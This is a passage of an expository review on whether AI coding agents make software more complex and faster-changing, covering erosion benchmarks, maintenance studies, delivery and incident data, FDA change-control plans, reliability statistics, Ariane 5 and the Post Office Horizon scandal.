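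Agents also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the code that five agents and human programmers added in pull requests. Claude Code's additions had a median nesting depth of four levels, compared with three for the other groups, and the most branches per line. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines. The differences in nesting and branching were real but tiny, and who wrote the code accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

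Branch counts are a poor measure of how the parts of a program depend on one another. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examines those dependencies in 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic tools and 77 that had not. It counts "architectural smells", patterns of dependencies that tend to make a program hard to change. In a cyclic dependency, for example, package A needs B, B needs C, and C needs A, so a programmer can't safely change one without thinking about all three.

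After adoption, the Java projects' code grew by 12.8% relative to the controls, while the number of smells rose by 1.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the new code diluted the smells without removing them. Still, their result bears more closely on Perrow's kind of complexity than a branch count does, and it does not support the view that agents tangle a program's structure. However, it covers only the first six months after adoption and only links inside a single program, not connections between different companies' services.

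If size explained the whole increase, AI would still make software more complex in a weaker sense, because an engineer looking for a lost payment has to search the entire codebase, however tidy the average line is. But the remedy would then be to write less code or delete some, rather than to have agents write simpler code.

### What happens when agents keep editing their own code

In a live project, people and agents edit the same files, so it is hard to tell whose habits the scores reflect. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build programs alone. Each of its 36 problems is given to the agent in three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages, the tool must handle JavaScript and C++, search for patterns, correct what it finds, and finally handle three more languages. If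 the agent wrote the first version only for Python, it will have a lot to rewrite. At each stage, the agent has its earlier code but no memory of the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic score above 10. They weighted each function by its score times the square root of its length in lines. The payment function above has a weight of 5 × √10, or about 16. If the program's only other function had a score of 20 and 64 lines, its weight would be 20 × 8 = 160, and erosion would be 160 ÷ 176, or 91%.

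Erosion increased in 77% of the runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 and became seven times as complex. It wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options, though one shared helper function could have handled all seven. None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

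Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 Python projects on GitHub, which had an average erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion had increased in 53% of the GitHub projects too, so this kind of decay is common in software that people maintain, though it was slower than in the agents' programs.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The agents were writing small programs from scratch, and one bloated function affects a small program's score far more than a large library's. Each stage also required a substantial new feature, whereas the researchers sampled at most 30 commits from each human project's history, and a commit can be a one-line fix. Finally, the agents' standard instructions were to solve the problem, with no mention of keeping the code tidy.

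Agents seem to do much less damage to established software. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had four models update published Python projects to their next release. Average erosion started at 0.33 and changed by about 0.001 or less, even when the agents got no advice on quality. However, most of the code was still the original, so one update could hardly have changed the average much.

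Newer models did not reliably write less eroded code. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, erosion fell from 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

### Whether agents' code is harder to build on

A high complexity score matters more if it affects later work. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this on real projects in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the contents of some functions, had an agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on both the rewritten code and the original human code.

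The agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in cyclomatic or cognitive complexity did not explain which tasks failed. A change in how the code handled bad input or errors was a better indicator. An agent's version might, for example, return a default value without warning where the human version would stop and report an error. When an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, such a change nearly doubled the odds that it was the human-written one.

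A function that suppresses an error may have as many branches as one that reports it, and it may pass every test written for it, but other code that relies on the error being reported can fail. Complexity scores miss interactions like this. An AI judge traced about a fifth of the failures on agent code to changes of this kind, and most of the other failures remain unexplained.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents make the later changes starting both from the developers' code and from the agent's own. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later changes when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers'.

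Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions failed tests from earlier in the sequence. When the inherited code passed all of those tests, the agents did about as well as they did on the developers' code, and the estimated difference of 2.7 points could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents were leaving faults unrepaired rather than writing code that was hard to work with.

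The results of the two experiments conflict. Both kept only code that passed the existing tests, but Patel and colleagues still found a disadvantage. This may be partly because Patel and colleagues used models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while Pan and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6-Luna and a DeepSeek model. Pan and colleagues also studied small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines. In a change that small, an agent has fewer chances to alter some unnoticed behaviour.

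Unrepaired faults accumulate over longer sequences of tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 connected development goals across seven projects. Scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when each task built on the last. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but broke existing functions faster than they repaired them. The highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

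None of these experiments had people build on agents' code. The closest evidence comes from the change histories of real files. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and over the whole period, which was at least six months for every file, the agents' files received 9% fewer changes. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to agents' files and 17% of the changes to people's.

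This could mean that the agents' files worked well, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may have avoided code they found hard to understand, or some files may not have been in use. Teams may also give agents more self-contained jobs, and the files for those jobs would need less attention no matter who wrote them. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files, so somebody still had to be able to understand them.

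Limited evidence also suggests that agents tend to leave code complexity unchanged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an earlier case study of one project in which agents' pull requests changed code complexity less often than people's did. This does not show that agents reduce complexity, and the difference could arise if agents were mostly given small tasks, which seldom require changing it.

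### Setting AI to simplify code

Programmers can ask an agent for simpler code. When Orlanski and colleagues' instructions included a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT-5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28. Both new averages are below the human projects' average of 0.34. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also passed every test less often, at 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%.

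Chapados and colleagues gave agents measurements of their code while they worked. After each edit, a program listed every function the agent had just changed whose cyclomatic score was above 6, with an instruction to reduce it. To separate the effect of the measurements from that of the request, other runs received the same general advice about clear code but no figures. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are recent but not Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest.

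On the problems from SlopCodeBench, the measurements removed nearly all the erosion that remained after the advice. GPT-6 Luna's erosion score fell from 0.70 to almost zero. The measurements made little difference for Claude Haiku 5.5, because the advice alone had already lowered its erosion by 0.38, to 0.05. When the agents received these measurements along with reports on untested lines, they passed 1.7 percentage points fewer of the hidden tests on average. Chance could explain this drop, but Chapados and colleagues don't rule out that the reports slightly lower the pass rate.

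An agent can meet such a limit by cutting one long function into several short ones. The program still makes the same decisions, but a reader now has to follow the calls between the pieces. To check for this, the researchers took each function that the program used only once and merged it back into the code that called it. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. Some of the simplification was still real, because total branching in those models' programs fell by 14% to 21%. Splitting a function can also help a reader. Of the 20 largest reductions that the researchers examined by hand, 17 had divided the code into separately testable parts, each with a clear name and purpose.

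Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to stay correct for longer as agents keep extending it. Their experiments could not show this because the programs were small and the sequences of changes were short. They propose a benchmark with many more rounds of changes to compare the cost and correctness of later work on code written with and without the feedback.

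## Whether AI makes systems change faster

The second premise of the argument is that AI speeds up the rate at which engineered systems change. Speed in this sense can refer to four different things:

- how fast people and agents write code
- how fast teams merge changes
- how fast teams release those changes
- how fast the behaviour of the running system changes

In a bank's payment service, the rates of writing, merging and releasing code can differ widely from each other and from the rate at which the service's behaviour changes. An agent might write five versions of a feature in a morning, and the team might merge only one. The team might then hold that change for a month and release it with thirty others. If the change only tidied the code, customers would notice no difference even after the release. Behaviour can also change when nobody at the bank has written any code, for example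 if a supplier replaces the fraud-detection model that the service uses. Predictability depends mostly on changes in behaviour, but the main datasets cover writing, merging and releasing.

### How speed relates to failures

A simple identity connects the pace of change with the number of failures:

failures per month = changes per month × failures per change

The last term is the change failure rate, the share of changes put into service that cause a failure needing repair. Suppose the bank releases 100 changes a month and 4% of them fail, so it has four failures. It then adopts coding agents and releases 200 changes a month. At the same failure rate, it has eight failures. If better testing halves the rate to 2%, it still has four. At 3% it has six, so failures become more common even though each change is less likely to cause one.

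The identity is true by definition, so it can't settle whether AI causes more failures, but it shows that a figure for speed means little without a failure rate for the same systems. It leaves out how much harm each failure does, as well as failures that no change caused, such as a broken disk or a sudden rush of customers.

### How much faster software changes

In a survey by Atlassian, a maker of project-management software, 87% of developers said that AI helps them write and ship code faster. But 72% reported at least as much friction as before across the whole process of delivering software, according to TechRadar's *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner*. Among the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the jump in lines added disappeared after two months.

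The largest set of data on what happens after code is written comes from CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code changes in sequences of steps called workflows. The company analysed 28 million workflows from September 2025 and found that the average number per day had risen by 59% in a year. The increase was only 4% at the median team, and the bottom quarter of teams saw no measurable increase.

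An average can rise this much even if most teams run no more workflows than before. Suppose nine teams each run two workflows a day in both years, while a tenth team goes from 10 to 30. The average rises from 2.8 to 4.8, or 71%, but the median stays at 2. The busiest team in CircleCI's data ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly ten times as many as the busiest team the year before.

The growth also came mainly from code that was still in preparation. CircleCI counted workflows separately for feature branches, the copies on which programmers and agents prepare changes, and for the main branch, where merged changes go:

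| Rank of team by activity | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| 90th percentile | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| 95th percentile | +85.1% | +26.2% |

At the median, activity rose on the copies and fell slightly on the code that customers eventually use. CircleCI's follow-up, based on data from March 2026, found slightly better results. At the median, main-branch activity was level with the year before and feature-branch activity was up 7.7%. The 20 organisations with the most main-branch activity had increased theirs by 72%. CircleCI picked those 20 for their high activity, so their results show that a team can merge much faster, but not that other teams would if they copied the same methods.

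These figures are only a rough guide to speed. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a workflow is neither a release nor a finished feature. An agent that needs five attempts to get a change to pass may set off five workflows. CircleCI also attributes the growth to AI without comparing teams that used a lot of AI with teams that used little.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) does relate speed to AI use. Faros AI, which sells software that tracks engineering work, used two years of records from the tools of 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest people used AI with the two quarters when the most did.

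Merged changes per developer rose by 16.2% between the low-AI and high-AI quarters. Releases per week fell by 11.7%, though only about a tenth of the data covered releases. Faros AI suggests that reviewers have become the bottleneck. Its previous report, on a different sample of companies, found a 98% rise in merged changes. Some web pages, including Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026*, wrongly credit that figure to DORA, another research group. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* makes clear that the figure is Faros's own.

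Faros AI also found that the ratio of lines deleted to lines added had risen almost tenfold. Developers may have been replacing poor AI-written code soon after accepting it, or they may have been clearing out old systems. Faros acknowledges that it can't tell from its data which explanation is right, though only the first would mean that much of the extra speed was wasted.

By early 2026, AI had clearly increased the amount of code in preparation, but it had done much less to speed up merging at typical teams, and there is little sign that these teams released changes more often. This may already be out of date, because agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests by themselves in Faros's data, and their share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled between March and September 2026. The few very fast teams also matter disproportionately if many other systems rely on their software.

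### Whether failures rise as well

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) covers both speed and failures. DORA is a research programme at Google Cloud, and nearly 5,000 people who work with software took part in its 2025 survey. It combines their answers into two scores:

- **Throughput** covers how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach service once someone has saved it, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release.
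- **Instability** covers the change failure rate and the share of releases that are unplanned repairs after an incident.

People who used, relied on and trusted AI more reported both higher throughput and higher instability than otherwise similar people. If those two scores reflect more frequent releases and a higher failure rate, the number of failures rises faster than either, because it equals the number of releases multiplied by the failure rate. A team with 10% more releases and a 10% higher failure rate has 21% more failures.

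DORA describes its survey results as comparisons between people, so they do not establish that AI was the cause. A team under pressure to deliver, for example, might both adopt AI and take more risks. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

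DORA found no evidence that faster repair makes up for more frequent failures. It checked whether instability did less harm where people used more AI, and teams with unstable releases still reported worse products and more burnout.

A later report, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), reuses the 2025 survey and describes the instability as a temporary effect of learning to use AI. TechTarget reported that Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, said it was no surprise that throughput improved before stability did. That may be right, but two surveys in a row have found the problem and neither shows it fading. The 2026 report also uses hypothetical figures to illustrate what the instability might cost. If a company goes from 50 releases a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 with a 6% rate, its failures increase from 2.5 a year to about 3.4. If each failure stops a service for four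 hours at $100,000 an hour, the company loses an extra $344,000 a year.

CircleCI reports a different kind of failure, in workflows on the main branch. Only 70.8% of these workflows succeeded in September 2025, the lowest share in more than five years, though the figure had recovered to 76.7% by March 2026. Most of these failures do not count as failures in the identity, because a test stopped the bad change before release, but they do mean that more changes needed repair before they could be released.

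Faros AI's figures for live systems are much worse. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% between the low-AI and high-AI quarters, and incidents per merged change rose by 242.7%. Faros concludes that a merged change is now more than three times as likely to lead to an incident.

These figures are inconsistent. If merged changes per developer rose by 16.2% and incidents per change by 242.7%, monthly incidents should have risen by about 298% (1.162 × 3.427 ≈ 3.98), five times the rise Faros reports. The figures would be consistent only if the number of developers had fallen by 60%.

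The explanation may lie in how Faros combined its teams. It calculated a percentage change for each team, and averages of such percentages do not multiply in the way the underlying numbers do. Here are two invented teams:

| | Merged changes a month | Incidents a month | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 → 200 (+100%) | 4 → 6 (+50%) | 4% → 3% (−25%) |
| Team B | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 4 → 4 (0%) | 4% → 20% (+400%) |
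| Average of the two percentages | +10% | +25% | +188% |
| Both teams added together | 200 → 220 (+10%) | 8 → 10 (+25%) | 4% → 4.5% (+14%) |

Averaged across the two teams, incidents per change seem to have nearly tripled, but combining the teams' data gives an increase of only 14%. The results differ because Team B merged far fewer changes while having the same number of incidents. The mismatch in Faros AI's figures could also arise because different companies supplied data for different measures. Faros AI required data from at least six companies for each measure, but they did not have to be the same companies each time.

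The rise in monthly incidents is safer to use because it does not depend on a ratio. If it came from the same teams as the 16.2% rise in merged changes, and those teams stayed the same size, incidents per change would have risen by about 36%. That would still be a serious deterioration, but much smaller than the one Faros describes.

Even the 57.9% may be partly due to causes other than AI. AI use has grown over time, so the quarters with the most AI use are mostly the later ones, and Faros AI had no comparison group of teams that didn't use AI. A company that gained customers over those two years, or became better at recording incidents, would show the same pattern. Faros and CircleCI also both stand to benefit from the conclusion that AI has created a delivery problem, and CircleCI's report ends by offering its own product as the remedy.

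Faros AI and DORA disagree about which companies are at risk from AI. DORA argues that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so well-run teams benefit and badly run ones suffer. Faros says its data contradict this, because companies with strong engineering practices saw the same decline in quality as the rest. It objects that surveys record how developers feel, and that feelings lag behind events. Faros's records avoid that problem, but they do not show what would have happened to the same companies without AI. Both sources find that failures have risen along with AI use.

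### The case for small, frequent changes

Many software engineers would dispute that faster change is more dangerous, because they think many small, easily reversed changes are safer than a few large ones. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the researcher Gene Kim recalls releases that took hundreds of error-prone manual steps and were so disruptive that teams dared to attempt them only once a year. He writes that the *State of DevOps* research found in 2013 that several releases a day were practical and that reliability seemed to require smaller, far more frequent releases.

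Releasing changes in smaller batches can lower a team's change failure rate without improving its code, so some of the apparent benefit comes from how the rate is calculated. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault that will show up in service. If a team releases 50 changes separately, about 1% of its releases will fail. If it releases all 50 together, the chance that the release fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The expected number of faults across the 50 changes is 0.5 in both cases.

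Small releases help most after something goes wrong. If a release contains one change, engineers know where to look, and a rollback removes only that change. If it contains 50, there are 50 possible causes, plus 1,225 pairs of changes that might conflict, and a rollback also removes the changes that worked. Small changes may also contain fewer faults, because reviewers can check them more thoroughly. DORA suspects that AI use is associated with more instability partly because it produces larger batches of code, which are harder to review.

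There is some evidence that changes are getting larger. In Faros AI's data, the average pull request grew by 51.3% between the low-AI and high-AI quarters, and the number of files it touched grew by 59.7%. Merges also rose and releases fell, so each of these figures points away from small, frequent releases. The percentages aren't reliable enough to multiply together, but if they all applied to a single team of constant size, each of its releases would contain about a third more merged changes and twice as many changed lines. Claude Code's large pull requests, in the earlier comparison of agents, also suggest that agents don't always keep changes small by default.

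A team can limit the size of changes, however. An agent will split its work into small steps if instructed to, even when a person would find the extra steps boring. CircleCI recommends giving an agent one limited change at a time and testing that change before opening a pull request. DORA found that in teams that worked in small batches, AI improved product quality more but increased people's sense of their own effectiveness slightly less. DORA thinks AI makes people feel effective largely by producing a lot of code quickly. If so, small batches may make AI feel less useful to programmers even as the product improves, which may discourage teams from working this way.

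The structure of a system limits how small its releases can be. In an Adidas case study that Kim cites in DORA's report, teams with loosely coupled software and fast test results became 20% to 30% more productive in a trial of AI tools, by measures such as the number of pull requests. The teams whose work was tightly coupled to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. A team that must coordinate with five others to release its part will tend to save up changes, however quickly an agent writes them.

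The argument for small changes also depends on finding faults soon. Suppose a team releases 50 changes a day and one of them introduces a rounding error that nobody notices for a week. By then the team has released about 350 more changes, some of which may depend on the faulty one, so rolling it back is no longer simple. Kim concludes that when AI speeds up development, the people and tests that control it must speed up too. If a team writes code ten times faster but finds its mistakes no sooner, it loses much of the protection that small changes gave it.

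### Systems that need approval before they change

An online shop can release fifty changes a day because it doesn't need anyone's permission. The maker of a medical device or a railway signalling system often has to satisfy a regulator first. In several industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

The main claim in a safety case for a hypothetical program that flags suspected bleeding in brain scans might be that the program is acceptably safe for adult patients in hospitals where a radiologist also reads every scan. This would rest on narrower claims that the program finds most bleeds, that the radiologist will see a missed one in time, and that staff will notice if the program stops working. Evidence such as test results and staff training records would support each of these narrower claims.

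The argument assumes a fixed design because its evidence comes from one version in one setting. If version 1 found 950 of 1,000 bleeds in a test, that result is weak evidence about version 2, which has learned from new scans. Version 2 might find 970 overall but miss a rare kind that version 1 caught. The claim about radiologists may still hold after the update, but the claim about detection needs new evidence.

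When engineers edit ordinary code, they can often reuse part of the old safety evidence by showing that the edit cannot affect a certain function. This is much harder with a retrained model, because its output for almost any scan may have changed. Using AI to build a system therefore fits the traditional safety case better than using AI as part of the system, provided that someone can still trace what each change affects.

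The manufacturer may not control when the model changes. If its program sends scans to a model that a supplier runs, the supplier can replace the model without the manufacturer changing its code or releasing a new version. The safety case then describes a system that is no longer in use. The manufacturer can insist on a fixed version in its contract and test any new version before switching. This gives it time, but if the supplier withdraws the old version, the manufacturer has to switch by the supplier's deadline or take its product out of service.

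The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to approve some changes before anyone makes them. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell an AI-enabled device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three things:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
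- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

For the brain-scan program, the planned change might be retraining with images from new models of scanner. The methods might require every new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of scans not used to develop it, with no more false alarms than the current version. The assessment would consider, for example, whether improving results on new scanners could worsen them on old ones. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release each version that meets these conditions without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes outside the plan may still need one. Teaching the program to look for tumours would probably be such a change.

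The FDA first proposed such plans in a 2019 white paper, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, which it replaced in August 2025. The guidance does not bind manufacturers. The agency's priorities for 2026 include finalising similar guidance for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

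Under a change plan, the manufacturer claims that any version meeting certain conditions is safe, rather than that one design is safe. The safety argument then depends much more on the tests, and faster development can make those tests less reliable. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If AI lets the manufacturer produce 20 such versions and it tests them all independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A plan can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or by requiring new scans for a final test.

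Change plans also work best when the manufacturer knows what it will change. It can describe its own retraining in advance, but it may know almost nothing about the next general-purpose model from an outside supplier. If the plan allowed for a replacement, the manufacturer could still test that model under the agreed methods, but the FDA would have to judge the likely effects of the change before anyone could describe it in detail.

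For cars, UN Regulation No. 156, which the European Union and Japan apply, requires carmakers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether the new software could affect anything the authorities approved when they allowed that type of car on the road, such as its braking or steering. An update to the music player can usually go out straight away, but if an update changes the approved behaviour of the brakes, the carmaker must go back to the authorities. This applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so using an agent to write a braking update faster does not shorten the time the authorities take to approve it.

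## Relying on behaviour that is presumed correct

Every engineer relies on parts that somebody else made. A programmer at the bank does not check the processor that adds up the balances or the clock that dates each payment, and would never finish any work if they did. The third premise of the argument concerns behaviour that is presumed correct, meaning that others rely on it without having evidence proportionate to what depends on it.

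The same program can therefore be adequately tested for one use and only presumed correct for another. Suppose the bank tests a currency converter on 1,000 sums and every answer is right. That is ample evidence for a web page that shows tourists a rough exchange rate. If another team later uses the unchanged converter to settle payments with foreign banks, it is presuming that the converter is correct.

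The settlement team's trust in the converter would be justified if they had run it beside the old system for six months and compared every result. If they had written down a condition that the converter needs, such as no payment exceeding £10 million, the team would have a stated design assumption. Such an assumption may be false, but an engineer who plans to accept larger payments can find and check it. A clerk who looks up a holiday budget on the converter is using it but not relying on it, because little depends on the answer. The US National Academies recommend that engineers state their dependability claims explicitly and give more prominence to their assumptions about the environment. They expect many practitioners to find this radical.

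### What a record without failures can support

People usually trust a machine because it has worked so far. Statisticians can use a record without failures to put an upper bound on the machine's failure rate. If a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). When λ equals 3/T, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and at higher failure rates it is smaller. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is three failures per 1,000 hours.

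The figure engineers quote most often for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not an extravagant demand. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from any one critical system, and each aircraft has many. But a system's record can support the figure only after about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

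In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli also asked whether fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement would be faster. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

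The wait for the next bug gets longer because people first find the bugs that cause trouble most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more operation than in 1990. They say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They add that as simulation increases, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results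 is correct.

### How changes use up the evidence

Suppose a company has 10,000 warehouse robots that run around the clock, and it updates their software every week. Between updates, the robots run for a total of 10,000 × 168 = 1.68 million hours. If none fails, the bound for that week's version is 3 ÷ 1.68 million, or about 1.8 failures per million hours. A fleet that failed at this rate would have about three failures a week, or 156 a year. The company could accept that rate for dropped boxes but not for crushed workers.

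If the evidence from all 52 of the year's releases could be combined, it would total 87 million failure-free hours and the bound would be 52 times lower. If the company instead released daily and no evidence carried over, each version would have only 240,000 hours and the bound would rise to 12.5 per million hours. The robots might be just as reliable under either schedule, but with daily releases the company would have less evidence about the version in use. A faster pace of change can therefore make a system less predictable even if no release makes it worse.

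Whether earlier evidence still applies after a change depends on what the change could have affected. Mechanical engineers often build trust in a design through a series of small improvements, each in service long enough to establish its own record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accept the same reasoning for software only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. For instance, if a separate processor controls the robots' emergency stop and the update altered only the route planner, the earlier operating hours can still count as evidence for the emergency stop, but not for the planner. This also requires that the robots do the same kind of work as before and that staff were able to notice failures when they happened.

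Even slight doubt about the change can outweigh a long record of reliable operation. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption holds and cautiously supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If past evidence suggests a one in 100,000 chance of the emergency stop failing when needed, and engineers are 99.9% sure the update didn't affect it, the cautious estimate for the new version is about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the update, so a better record for the old version would hardly lower the estimate.

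When a company retrains a model, most of its earlier hours in service no longer count, for the same reason that its safety case needs new evidence. Reviews, tests before release and the developers' past successes are also evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that they add less than people tend to think. If all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, the next system has an 11/12 chance of succeeding and about an 8% chance of failing.

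### Ariane 5

The first flight of Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a well-known case of a design assumption that stopped being true. The European rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its guidance units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

One routine in that software, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had considered what would happen if a value was too large, but they protected only some of the conversions, to save computing time. They reasoned correctly that the unprotected values could never grow that big on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance unit shut itself down. The backup, which ran identical software, had just done the same. The main computer then treated an error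 message from the guidance unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The official inquiry found that the people involved had agreed on the assumption about speed, but that it was hard to find in the documentation. The specification for the reused unit contained no data on Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody tested the unit in a simulated Ariane 5 launch, which would have exposed the fault. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence about similar launches, but the unit had no failure-free hours on the new path. The inquiry recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, and criticised the opposite assumption.

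### Horizon and the presumption in English law

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, the view that the Ariane inquiry rejected. They have done so since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. If the defence now produces evidence that the computer was not operating correctly, whoever relies on the record must satisfy the court that it was, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Records Evidence*.

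The right to challenge the presumption did little to help the sub-postmasters who ran local Post Office branches. Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system introduced in 1999, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. Defendants needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, defendants could point only to the shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that no sub-postmaster could have seen and did not disclose them. The article also reports that the Post Office had lobbied the Law Commission for the change in the law.

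The High Court found Horizon unreliable in 2019. In 2024 Parliament overturned around 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence, and by the end of September 2026 over 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for many of the sub-postmasters, argues that the Law Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault. The same belief can make a bad system's record look good. Each time Horizon showed a false shortfall and the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, the Post Office recorded a theft instead of a system failure.

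The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes them to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. The old law, section 69, may not have been much better. It still applied when some branches were using Capture, a program that predated Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that by May 2026 appeals against two convictions based on Capture had reached the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office was contesting them.

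If the court finds those convictions unsafe, they will show that a duty to prove that a computer worked does not protect defendants when courts accept weak proof. The House of Lords once held that a store detective who was familiar with the tills could vouch for the records of a shop's computer by saying that the store had had no trouble with it, and a sub-postmaster's accuser could have given the same kind of evidence about Horizon.

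### Proposals for reform, and evidence from AI

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to cover software-generated evidence, including evidence from AI, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The consultation closed that April, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

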